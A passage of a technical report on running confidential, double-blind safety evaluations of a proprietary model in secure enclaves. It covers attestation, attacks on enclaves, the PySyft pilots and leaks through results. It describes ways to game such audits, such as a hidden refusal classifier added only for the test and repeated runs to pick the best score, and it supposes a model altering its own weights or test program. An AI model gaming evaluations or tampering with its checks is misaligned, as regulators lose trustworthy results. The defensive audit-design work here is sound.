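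The secrecy is also incomplete. Fan and colleagues protect the prompts but treat the weights as public. *ROSETTA* (2026) protects both, but it makes the architecture public and assumes both sides follow the protocol. Hiding the prompts and weights does not prove that M was the model tested, since a developer could supply another model's weights. If M's service includes a filter that reads prompts, the filter would also have to work on encrypted text.

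### A model that reads the records

The institute may also want to know whether M's training data contained close paraphrases of its prompts. Checking this requires searching the data, which the developer is unlikely to let outsiders read. One proposed solution is an "auditor in a box", an open-weight model that reads the data inside an enclave. The two sides first sign a plan that lists the inputs, the instructions to the auditing model, any ordinary code, and the permitted outputs. If the plan allows only a yes or a no, each run can reveal at most one bit of information, however badly the auditing model behaves.

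Because the model is open, either side can practise on its own copy until it finds wording that fools the model. A secret model would be harder to fool, but it could leak information through its verdicts. A majority vote among five models from different suppliers would reduce that risk, since three would have to collude. The model will also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool it, so the plan needs an appeals process. The accused side could submit missing context for the enclave to consider, and a public log could record every attempt, so that others could see if a side kept trying for a better verdict.

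The more serious weakness is that the model can assess only what it receives. If the developer submits a cleaned copy of its training data, the assessment is worthless, so human auditors still have to inspect how the data reach the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a working prototype of a similar idea and reports that its confidentiality measures somewhat reduce its usefulness and speed.

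The table compares the six options as they would apply to M.

| Form of access | Who can read the prompts and answers | Who can read the weights and code | What the parties must trust | Tests it permits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API with a no-logging contract | Institute; developer if it breaks the contract | Developer; institute keeps its own test code | Developer keeps its promise and serves M | Questions and answers, long agent tasks; log probabilities and fine-tuning if offered | Usage fees and staff time |
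| Developer's premises | Institute; developer if it monitors its machines | Developer; institute sees as much as the agreement allows | Developer does not watch; evaluators keep secrets | All, including activations and fine-tuning | Travel, a secure site, long agreements |
| Transfer of weights | Institute only | Both sides | Institute's security and honesty; developer sent M | All | Hardware, export clearance, risk of theft |
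| Enclave | Institute sees its prompts; answers go only where agreed | Developer sees the weights; each side reviews code, perhaps with parts blacked out | Chip maker, enclave software, no collusion with the operator | Questions and answers, log probabilities; activations if approved; agent tasks with difficulty | Legal work and code review; under 7% extra computing |
| Pure cryptography | Institute only, or whoever the protocol names | Developer sees the weights; both know the architecture | The mathematics; both sides follow the protocol | Short questions and answers on small models | Minutes per token at eight billion weights |
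| Open model in an enclave | Both see the instructions; only the agreed verdict leaves | The reading model is public; M's weights are not needed | The enclave, the model's judgement, complete records | Checks of logs, documents and training data | Agreeing the plan, inspecting where data come from |

### How much assurance the regulator needs

Brundage and colleagues link access to confidence through four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks or months testing one system through an API. They can try several versions, see log probabilities and switch filters off, but they largely take the company's statements at face value. AAL-2 takes months and adds internal documents, staff interviews and "grey-box" access, which shows some of what happens inside the model. Auditors also check that the model they tested is the one in use.

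AAL-3 is a multi-year engagement with "white-box" access to everything, including weights and training data. AAL-4 is meant to detect deliberate deception, even by a well-funded company, and includes short-notice hardware inspections. Brundage and colleagues give very rough costs of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, they considered only AAL-1 achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year and thought the higher levels might follow in 2027 with heavy investment.

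These levels describe audits of companies, so the institute could not claim AAL-3 just by testing M in an enclave. They still help separate how deeply an evaluator looks from how much it takes on trust. The 600-prompt test needs only M's answers, which is AAL-1 access. But the regulator also wants proof that M was the model tested and that the same system is on sale. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to check that the audited model matches the deployed one only at AAL-2 and above. An enclave suits a test that needs shallow access but strong evidence, though the service in C needs its own checks.

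### A rule for choosing

1. If the question concerns records, use an agreed open model in an enclave, and have auditors inspect where the records come from.
2. If evaluators need to explore the model's internals freely or retrain it, send them to the developer's premises, or transfer the weights if the developer and export law allow it. On the premises, they should use only prompts they can afford to lose.
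3. If the test needs only answers and the prompts are easy to replace, use the API under a no-logging contract.
4. If a leak would ruin the test and the developer will not release the weights, use an enclave, provided both sides accept the chip maker, the operator and the code.
5. If they cannot agree on the hardware, use cryptography for a small model, or find a third party that both sides trust.

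Under the rule, an enclave suits M because the test consists of short questions and answers, a leak would ruin it, and the developer will not release the weights. The enclave should run in A, on a cloud company's machine, so that the weights stay in the country and the developer does not control the hardware. An agreed open model inside the same enclave could identify refusals, since the answers cannot leave it under the terms. The institute should first try this grader on its own sample answers.

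If the institute decides it cannot trust the machine's operator, it could still send 100 of its prompts through the API and then retire them. If the model refused 97 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate would be about 91.5% to 99.0%. That is much wider than the interval from the full test, but the other 500 prompts would remain secret.

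## Checking the secure enclave before sending anything secret

The enclave for M will run on a cloud company's machine in A. The company's staff can restart that machine, replace most of its software and open its case. Before the institute sends its prompts or the developer sends the weights, each needs evidence that the enclave is genuine, that it has loaded the agreed software, and that nothing they send can end up anywhere else.

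### How an enclave hides data from the operator

Cloud companies usually share one machine among many customers by giving each a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer. A program called the hypervisor creates the virtual machines, divides the memory between them, and can normally read everything inside them. Early enclaves such as Intel's SGX protected a single program, which developers had to adapt. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, so ordinary software can run inside with few changes.

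Trask and colleagues explain that the protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip makes a separate key for encrypting memory each time an enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. Data are readable inside the processor, which encrypts them before sending them to the memory chips. The hypervisor still allocates the memory and can pause or stop the enclave, but it can read the data only in encrypted form. It can also detect when the enclave is busy. Refusals are often short, so an operator who timed each of M's answers might be able to guess the score.

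Language models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory outside the main processor's protection. NVIDIA's H100 therefore has its own key and produces its own signed report. The main processor and the GPU set up an encrypted link, so anyone tapping the physical connection sees only scrambled data.

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 13 H100s. The GPUs constantly exchange partial results, so the links between them need protection too. NVIDIA designed its next generation, Blackwell, to encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, and it markets its Vera Rubin racks as extending the protection across 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* reports that Intel is concentrating on TDX and adding trusted input/output, which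 is meant to protect exchanges with attached devices. Trask and colleagues used only one H100, but if M needs a cluster, the institute will have to check a report from every processor and GPU in it.

### Attestation step by step

The hardware and software that must behave correctly for an enclave's guarantees to hold make up its trusted computing base. For M this includes the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it), the operating system and the program that runs the test. With attestation, the institute can check most of this from B:

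1. Each layer of software hashes the next before starting it. The chip keeps a running value R and updates it to H(R, h), where h is the new layer's hash and H is the hash function. If anyone changes a layer or loads the layers in a different order, the final value changes, and software that starts later cannot restore it.
2. The chip signs a report containing these values, the firmware versions and certain settings. The signature leads back to the manufacturer's certificate.
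3. The report also includes a nonce, a random number that the institute has just chosen. Without it, the operator could replay a genuine report from last month, before someone changed the software.
4. At start-up the enclave creates a pair of keys and puts the public one in the report. The institute sends its prompts over a channel tied to that key, so that another machine cannot show the enclave's report and receive the prompts itself.
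5. The institute compares everything with the values it expects, and sends the prompts only if all of them match. The developer makes its own check before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. Neither has to rely on the other's verdict.

The fourth step is weaker than it looks. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying a report to an encrypted connection. None of them stopped an attacker from relaying a legitimate server's report while the user encrypted data for a malicious machine, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The protocol checks what software is running but not where. This flaw affected real products, including Meta's private processing system for WhatsApp. The institute can reduce the risk by finding out beforehand which physical processor the cloud company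 will use and rejecting reports from any other.

### One check, with a mismatch

Suppose the machine has an Intel processor and one H100. The institute requests a report and compares it with its list. The values here are invented, and real hashes are much longer.

| Item | Expected | In the report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Leads to Intel's certificate | Leads to Intel's certificate | Pass |
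| Processor | The one the cloud company named | Same | Pass |
| Nonce | 5f1c | 5f1c | Pass |
| Debug mode, which lets the operator read memory | Off | Off | Pass |
| Firmware version | 8 or later | 9 | Pass |
| Operating system | a41e | a41e | Pass |
| Test program | 73d0 | c8b2 | Fail |
| GPU | Genuine H100, protection on | Genuine H100, protection on | Pass |
| Channel key | 0e97 | 0e97 | Pass |

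The institute sends nothing. It knows that the test program differs from the agreed one, but the hash gives no clue to whether someone has added a line that copies out the prompts or merely updated a library. Its next steps could be:

1. Save the report and tell the developer, which should hold back the weights.
2. Ask whoever launched the enclave for the exact program it loaded and the source code behind it.
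3. If the difference is a mistake, load the agreed version. If it is a change that both sides want, review the change and agree on a new expected hash.
4. Restart the enclave and repeat the whole check with a new nonce.
5. If nobody can explain the difference, move to another machine and record the failure in the audit's findings.

Copying c8b2 into the list of expected values because everything else passed would make the check succeed every time without protecting anything. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, warns that this kind of complacency, including replacing real hash comparisons with empty signature checks, would be among the first things an adversary looked for.

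### Where the expected hash comes from

If the developer just told the institute to expect 73d0, a match would prove only that the enclave had loaded the developer's program, not what that program does. The hash covers the binary, which is the translated version of the source code that computers run. Binaries are very hard to inspect, so the institute needs to connect the hash to source code that someone has read.

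An attacker can alter a program while it is being compiled, so reading the source code is not enough. In the 2020 SolarWinds attack, intruders on the company's build server added code to its updates without changing the stored source. Government agencies and companies installed the altered updates.

A reproducible build solves this by making the translation fully predictable, so anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets an identical binary and therefore the same hash. The institute can rebuild the program itself or ask someone it trusts to do it. One honest rebuilder who publishes a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

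Making builds reproducible takes a lot of work. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) lists timestamps, file order and the folder where the build runs among the things that can alter a binary. Debian, a large free operating system, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that could not be reproduced fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release. Some builds also include digital signatures, which outsiders cannot recreate without the private key. This problem affected the system image in Google's 2026 pilot.

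Hugenroth and colleagues propose attestable builds for software that is hard to reproduce or that the owner will not publish. The build runs in an enclave, where a small protected program first records a hash of the source. The build then runs in a sealed-off area where it cannot change that record. At the end, the hardware signs a statement linking the enclave's software, the source and the finished binary. The statement goes into a transparency log, a public record that allows new entries but does not let anyone silently change existing ones.

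The prototype built large projects, including the Linux kernel, without changes to the source code. It added 42 seconds at the start and made builds about 14% slower, or up to 68% slower with stricter isolation.

This would suit M, because the code that runs it contains trade secrets. The developer could let one agreed reviewer read a fixed version of the code, and the institute could then use an attestable build to confirm that the binary in the enclave came from that version. Somebody still has to read the source, since malicious code also builds correctly. The institute would be trusting enclave hardware for the build as well as the test. If the same flaw affected both machines, an attacker could fake the link to the source and the report from the test.

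### What happens after start-up

Attestation describes what the enclave loaded. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins, where an administrator could change the program after the chip had signed the report, and the report would still look perfect. The parties remove remote logins, along with the keyboard, screen and any other feature that the test doesn't need. A bug in the remaining software could still let an attacker in.

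The hash also may not cover settings that can affect how a program behaves, such as a configuration file or a start-up option. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised such omissions when it audited the WhatsApp system. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, includes the hash of a configuration file in what the chip measures. Before anything else starts, a small program enforces the file's requirements and checks the GPUs.

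M's weights arrive after start-up, so the first set of hashes cannot include them. The test program also has to hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to a signed record. It has to do this in a fixed order and include the information that determines how the weights fit together. Otherwise two models that behave quite differently could share a hash without anyone having broken the hash function.

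Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tried to alter its own weights or test program, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. Current enclaves do not do this by themselves. Hugenroth and colleagues point out that on hardware such as SEV-SNP, the attested guarantees cover only start-up, so they had to build a separate barrier around untrusted code. The institute would need a similar barrier if it tested M as an agent that could run its own programs.

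### What researchers have broken

All of this depends on attackers being unable to extract the chip's secrets. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed an attack called TEE.fail that does this. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, as SecurityWeek reported, and control of its operating system. The attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), and the equipment costs under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025). The researchers extracted secret signing keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still counted as trusted. With those keys, they could run AI software without any protection while passing NVIDIA's checks.

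A second attack, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), followed in September 2026. It uses a device that the researchers built from $159 worth of parts. An attacker who already controls the machine's software needs one brief visit to install the device and can then work remotely. On Intel's TDX, the researchers could read a protected virtual machine's memory and make a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. A stricter optional setting prevents an attacker from reading another customer's memory this way, but it does not prevent the forged attestation.

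A forged report would defeat the arrangement for M. The institute would send its prompts to a program that could copy them, the developer might send its weights there too, and the program could return any score. The attacker might not need physical access to the machine in A. They could extract a signing key from another server with the same kind of chip, perhaps one bought for the purpose, and use it to sign reports anywhere. This is a stronger reason for the institute to check which processor signed the report.

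Some attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change an enclave's memory or forge its reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes another, which extracts a root secret from EPYC Milan, one generation of AMD's server chips.

The Milan attack also weakens one of the main arguments for trusting closed firmware. The institute cannot inspect or rebuild the lowest layers of the trusted computing base, because AMD and Intel keep them secret. Trask and colleagues reply that the firmware is the same for every customer, so an operator cannot use it to target one victim, and that the chip's signing key depends on the firmware version, so a machine that has not installed an update cannot pass as updated. But the chip derives that signing key from the root secret, so anyone who has the secret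 can produce the key for an updated version without installing the update.

### The makers' replies and the possible remedies

AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it does not plan to mitigate TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel has taken a similar position on this class of attack. Some descriptions of the technology are less careful, such as RAND's guide *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, which repeats one company's statement that enclaves are "tamper-proof against physical access".

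AMD did define its product's limits in advance, but enclaves are supposed to guard against the machine's operator, who has physical access to it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces the 2025 physical attacks to the way current processors encrypt memory and says that a fix requires hardware changes. Until then, the parties can make an attack harder.

Controlling the premises helps most against physical attacks. A guarded data centre with locked cages and cameras is much harder to attack than a server in a back room. The institute could send an inspector to examine the machine before the test, seal it and watch it until the enclave shuts down. The inspection should cover the memory as well as the case, because someone could have tampered with a part during delivery. The inspector could also choose the machine at random on the day of the test to make targeted tampering harder. If two of 20 machines had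 hidden devices, the inspector would have a 90% chance of choosing a machine without one.

Physical security in A does not stop someone from using a key stolen elsewhere, so the institute also needs to know that the report comes from the guarded machine. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse particular machines, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) addresses the related problem of showing that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. In both cases the institute has to trust whoever vouches for the machine.

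Requiring a minimum firmware version protects against flaws the manufacturer has already fixed. In February 2025, for example, Google found a weakness in how AMD's chips checked updates to microcode, the lowest level of their software, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. The institute should set the minimum just before the test and raise it if the manufacturer announces another fix. The requirement doesn't protect against flaws the manufacturer has decided not to fix.

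Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build on chips from several makers. If the results are identical, a user needs to trust only one of the makers and doesn't have to decide which. The institute could similarly run its test on an Intel machine and an AMD machine and compare the scores.

That protects the integrity of the result but weakens secrecy, because the prompts and the weights would be on both machines and an attacker would need to break only one. Suppose each machine has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that both results are false is 0.25%, but the chance that at least one machine leaks rises from 5% to almost 10%. In practice, the breaks are unlikely to be independent, since TEE.fail and DDRop each affected both companies' chips. Both machines would probably also use NVIDIA GPUs, so NVIDIA could undermine both runs.

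The institute could limit the damage by sending 300 prompts to each machine, but then it would no longer have two results to compare. Secure multi-party computation between the two machines would also protect secrecy, but it is far slower.

### When one government has power over the whole chain

Trusting the chip maker and the cloud company not to collude is harder when both answer to the same government. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and so are the largest cloud companies. If A is the United States, it might be able to order both companies to cooperate and forbid them to tell anyone. Anyone who holds the manufacturer's certification keys could produce a valid report for any software, without having the chip that supposedly signed it.

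The institute in B would bear most of this risk. A's government can put legal pressure on the developer, so it does not need to break an enclave to reach M's weights. The 600 prompts are in B, however, and breaking the enclave might be that government's best chance to read them. In principle, the government could also arrange for a forged report and a flattering score.

Moving the machine to B would shift the risk to M's weights, because B's police or intelligence services could demand access to the building, a route to the hardware that De Meulemeester and colleagues mention. The developer would also need to clear the export. A data centre in a third country, with inspectors from both sides, would make physical tampering harder for either government, but it would not affect A's power over the chip maker.

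Gloria Z thinks that relying only on manufacturers from one country would probably be unacceptable for verifying an international treaty, where governments have strong reasons to cheat. A's government has less to gain from cheating on an audit of M. It seems unlikely to risk exposing a secret capability and damaging its chip industry's reputation to read 600 safety prompts if they ask for ordinary dangerous advice. But if the prompts reveal what B knows about a particular weapon, the institute should keep them out of any machine that A can reach.

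Open hardware might eventually reduce the problem. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for the part of a chip that checks its firmware and holds its keys, and some commercial products already use such designs. Outsiders can examine a published design but cannot easily confirm that a factory followed it. The manufacturer would usually still generate or certify the keys, which Gloria Z considers the biggest unsolved question.

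For now, the two governments can treat a valid report from an inspected machine as good evidence that neither the developer nor the cloud company's staff cheated. It is much weaker evidence that A's government didn't cheat, and the audit's findings should include this limitation so that the regulator in C can decide whether it matters.

### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Attestation also assumes that nobody can forge the chip's signature by mathematics alone. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI saying that each company had found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat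 to the public. They named no algorithms and are withholding their methods.

The statement therefore does not show that anyone can forge an attestation report, but it doesn't rule this out either, because current reports generally use older kinds of signature. If the weaknesses turned out to affect one of these, an attacker might be able to calculate a signing key from public information. Locked cages would not prevent this, because the attacker would not need a device or a visit to the data centre.

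Experts disagree about how much to infer from the US National Security Agency's advice, issued three days earlier, to move to post-quantum methods faster. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves, which are very commonly used for signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He thinks RSA, an older method, and the larger curve P-384 might remain usable for a while. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the agency had already recommended P-384 and RSA in earlier guidance, so their appearance in the new advice reveals little. The head of the internet company Cloudflare, which was briefed on the discovery, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected (post quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

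The difference matters for the choice of hardware because Intel's published format for TDX reports has used a 256-bit curve, P-256, whereas AMD's SEV-SNP reports have used P-384. If Valsorda is right, Intel's signatures are the more urgent worry, but that is too uncertain to justify choosing AMD, given the other attacks on its chips.

Eight companies backed a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), including the large cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle but not the chip makers Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. A cloud company can update the encryption on its own connections, but the chip maker controls how the chip signs its reports. Intel plans to add post-quantum cryptography to its enclave technology, according to Tom's Hardware, although this may not help machines already in use.

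Without waiting for new chips, the institute and the developer should use post-quantum encryption on the channels that carry the prompts and weights, because an eavesdropper can record the traffic now and decrypt it years later. As soon as they have checked the enclave's report, they should also sign a copy themselves with a post-quantum signature and enter it in a transparency log. If someone later learns to forge the chip's signature, a fake report with an old date would have no matching entry in the log.

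## Running an evaluation in which neither side sees the other's material

An enclave protects a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. In the test of M, the developer and the institute also need protection from each other, because both will have programs and secrets inside the same enclave. OpenMined's PySyft software provides this by gathering each side's programs and files in the enclave and running nothing until both sides have approved the programs. This makes the evaluation double-blind, meaning that the developer never sees the prompts and the institute never sees the weights.

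### The procedure

Two pilots, in 2024 and 2026, followed much the same steps. For M they would be:

1. Each side makes a mock version of its material. The developer's mock is a small fake model that accepts and returns text in the same format as M. The institute's is ten invented prompts laid out like the real 600. Careless mismatches are the likeliest problem. If M writes out its reasoning before it answers and the mock doesn't, the institute's program may grade the reasoning by mistake. Some mismatches cause a crash, but others show up only as an odd score. The institute might also leave a real prompt in the mock file. No later step would reveal this, so a second person should check the file before it goes out.
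2. Each side writes its program using the other's mock. The developer's program loads M and generates answers, while the institute's sends the prompts, passes the answers to a grader and counts the violations. Either program could do something extra. The institute's could hide pieces of the weights in the results, and the developer's could copy the prompts or make M unusually cautious.
3. Both sides review both programs and sign a hash of the versions they approve. A trial run on the mocks catches ordinary mistakes. If the fake model always gives four harmful answers out of ten, the program should count four. A trial run would not catch code that stays harmless until it meets the real prompts, so a reviewer has to find that by reading.
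4. Both sides check the enclave's attestation. If the cloud company has loaded the wrong software, the hashes will not match, unless it can forge the report.
5. The developer sends the encrypted weights and the institute sends the encrypted prompts. The enclave hashes both as they arrive. If the institute sends 550 prompts instead of 600, or the developer switches models at the last minute, the hash will differ from the one that side signed beforehand. A developer that signed the hash of the wrong model in the first place would pass this check.
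6. The enclave runs the test. Whoever launched the enclave can turn it off, and has no other special power over it. A developer with that power could stop a run that it expected to go badly, blame a fault and ask for another. Both sides should therefore receive a log of every start and stop, and an interrupted run should count as an attempt.
7. The enclave sends the agreed result to the agreed recipients. If only the institute received the number, it could report a different one. The enclave should sign the result so that the regulator in C can check it.
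8. The enclave deletes its files and shuts down, which destroys the key to its memory. Anything left on the disk is unreadable, because the keys for the disk existed only in that memory. If somebody forgets to shut the enclave down, the secrets stay exposed to any flaw that researchers discover later. The cloud company's bill would show the extra hours.

The design in Trask and colleagues' paper lets both sides upload their secrets before they approve each other's code, and relies on PySyft to hold them until then. In the 2024 pilot, the files moved only after approval. That order seems better for M, because an attacker who exploited a flaw in PySyft during the review would find no files to steal.

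### The 2024 rehearsal

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the 2024 pilot, which OpenMined ran with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). The pilot used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's unreleased models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential tests. The enclave was on Microsoft's cloud and used an AMD processor and an H100 GPU.

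With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest, about 96% of the time, preparing and approving the computation.

Those 27 minutes are probably close to the minimum, because nobody had to negotiate over real secrets and the researcher proposing the test could see the model's whole architecture, which M's developer would not allow. Participants also found the process too technical and wanted something like the padlock icon that browsers show for a secure connection. Such an icon would save time, but somebody would still have to decide which checks it stood for and what counted as passing them.

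### The 2026 pilot

The 2026 pilot used a proprietary model and unpublished prompts. Google supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which it had described as the fastest and cheapest in the Gemini 2.5 family. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it separately. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI went first.

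AVERI's prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons. They belonged to a reserve set that no model had processed, and covered topics such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's institute used its own private prompts, written to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

The test ran on Google Cloud, in a virtual machine with Intel's TDX protection and one H100. Google's software sent the weights into the enclave, and PySyft managed the approvals. AVERI encrypted its prompts and decrypted the answers, which its own staff graded. According to OpenMined, Google saw neither the prompts nor the answers in either evaluation.

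Nobody published a score from the pilot. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The pilot is evidence that two organisations can carry out such a test, but it gives the public no information about how safe the model is. A regulator that needs a number should secure the right to see it before the test starts. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits from 2028 and publish summaries, though a summary need not contain a score.

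Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses in the setup:

- Some of Google's code was off limits. Rewriting the model's software to use only functions from open-source libraries would have been too much work, so proprietary functions remained that AVERI could neither inspect nor check against a list of approved functions. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system because of its private signing keys, although the source code is open and outside experts had validated the build process.
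- Google's own services verified the attestation report and signed the result.

In this pilot, Google owned the model, operated the cloud, wrote the code that AVERI couldn't read and vouched for the enclave. AVERI therefore had to trust that Google as a company had not built a way round the protections. The setup gave good protection against an accidental leak into training data, and probably against a curious employee, but Isaac and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, made too strong a claim when they wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The arrangement for M is somewhat better, because the cloud company is not the developer and the institute checks the chip maker's signature itself.

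AVERI took no payment for the work. Its policy is to refuse cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, but it accepts free use of models from several of these companies, including Google DeepMind. Brundage has suggested funding audits on a larger scale either from a pool of industry money or under a rule that lets companies pay for an audit but not choose the auditor.

### Approving code that nobody may read in full

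In the standard example of a joint secret computation, two millionaires want to know which of them is richer without revealing how much they have. They could use an enclave running a short program that takes in their bank balances, outputs the name of the richer one and deletes everything. Both can read the whole program before sending their balances, because it contains no secrets.

The developer's code for running M would reveal how the model is built, and the institute's scoring code might reveal what the institute is looking for. Each side therefore has to approve code it can't fully read, without knowing whether the hidden part copies its material out of the enclave.

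Trask and colleagues start from the observation that a complicated program consists of simpler functions, which consist of still simpler ones. Eventually the pieces are too basic to be trade secrets. A language model is mostly a long series of matrix multiplications and additions. The developer's arrangement of these operations is valuable, but the functions that perform them are in code libraries that anyone can read.

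The parties can therefore accept hidden lines of code if those lines call only functions on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data out. A tool called syft-restrict checks this when the developer submits the code. If the developer hides 300 lines of a 2,000-line program, the institute reads the other 1,700 and receives a signed confirmation that the hidden lines use only approved functions.

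Software checks of this kind matter because human reviewers miss things. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), a security notice, warns that PySyft 0.9.5 and earlier versions did not check submitted code for dangerous operations. They also ran approved programs without proper isolation, so a malicious program that a reviewer approved by mistake could take over the whole server. The 2026 pilot used version 0.10, which the notice does not list as affected.

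The allow-list can stop hidden code from sending the prompts out, but it can't ensure that the code returns M's answers unchanged. Suppose the 300 hidden lines include a small classifier that spots dangerous requests and replaces M's answer with a stock refusal. The classifier would pass the check because it also uses only multiplication and addition. It is a legitimate safety filter if the service in C uses it too, but if the developer added it only for the test, the score is worthless. The institute can't tell which is the case from the blacked-out code, so it also needs a hash of the hidden lines and later evidence that the service in C runs the same lines.

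Hidden code could also send signals through timing. It might run slightly slower whenever a prompt contained a certain word, and a cloud company working with the developer could detect the slowdown by watching how busy the GPU was. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that clusters would add to this risk, because the timing of messages between GPUs could also reveal information about the model.

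A different approach is to lock the code up instead of inspecting it. Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, put each side's program in its own sandbox inside the enclave. A program in a sandbox can't reach files, the network or other programs unless it has explicit permission. Before the test, the parties write a "Commitment Manifest" that lists who is taking part, which programs will run, what data each program may read, and who receives each output. For M, the manifest might say:

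- The developer's program may read the weights and the prompts, and may send answers only to the grader.
- The grader may read the prompts and the answers, and may output one whole number from 0 to 600.
- The institute and the developer both receive that number.

A small program in the enclave, the attestation agent, locks the manifest so that nobody can change it without a full reset. Each side checks the hardware's report and a signed copy of the manifest before sending anything. The agent rejects any incoming program whose requested permissions don't match the manifest. Neither side has to read the other's program, but both have to trust the agent and the sandbox. Thijsman and colleagues contrast this with Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, which restrict what leaves the environment but appear to let the programs inside see each other's data.

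The extra security increased running time by between almost nothing and 100%, depending mainly on how a program used memory. The prototype is far from being able to run M, though. Its tests used an ordinary AMD server processor and virtual machines with at most four gigabytes of memory. It does not encrypt its connections or verify who is submitting material, and Thijsman and colleagues leave both to a production version. It controls which channels exist but does not examine what passes through them. The developer's hidden classifier would work in the sandbox too, since the manifest allows that program to read prompts and send answers.

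*Cove* aims to reduce the work each audit takes. Existing designs use a custom protocol for each audit, so the parties must rebuild the whole chain of trust whenever the participants or the files change. *Cove* provides reusable parts that auditors can combine into longer procedures. Each part runs a computation in an enclave and produces a signed record. Its open-source version runs on Intel's TDX, and its creators demonstrated it on a confidential benchmark. If the institute tested M again next year, it might be able to keep most of the procedure and replace only the prompts and the weights, though somebody would still have to decide whether to trust any new code.

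Of the three designs, only PySyft's has been publicly used on a major developer's proprietary model, and even then the allow-list didn't cover some of the code. For M, the institute should accept redactions only where the developer can explain in general terms what the redacted lines do, and should ask for those lines to run in a sandbox if the hardware supports one. If some functions can't go on the allow-list, the institute should report this in the audit's findings.

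### What the result can give away

A result can reveal secrets even when every program behaves as agreed. The total for M is a whole number from 0 to 600, so it has 601 possible values and carries just over nine bits of information, about as much as two random letters. The developer's hidden code couldn't leak even one prompt through this total, and it would have to falsify the score to leak anything.

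More detailed results leak more information. Suppose the enclave also reports violations by topic, and nine of them come from 40 prompts about poisons. The developer then knows where M is weak and what the institute is looking for. It can train M to refuse questions about poisons, which may be good for the public but makes the next score on the same prompts less informative. AVERI's report to Google, which included qualitative findings, involved a similar trade-off.

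M's answers would reveal far more, because an answer usually makes the question obvious. A developer that saw a reply beginning with the ingredients of a particular explosive could guess the prompt. Letting the institute receive the answers also poses a risk to the developer. At 200 tokens each, 600 answers come to roughly half a megabyte of text, and a dishonest scoring program could replace some of that text with other data. A model with a trillion weights at eight bits each is about two million times larger, so nobody could steal it this way, but M's secret system prompt would easily fit.

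Error messages are an easily overlooked source of leaks. A program that crashes on prompt 317 may include that prompt in its error report. The parties should replace such messages with a short list of numbered error codes and test the codes on the mocks.

Repeated runs are also risky. If the developer could submit 50 versions of M and see each score, it could pick the highest scorer without reading a prompt. Part of that version's advantage would be luck, as with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. The institute should allow one run for each agreed version and use new prompts if the developer wants another.

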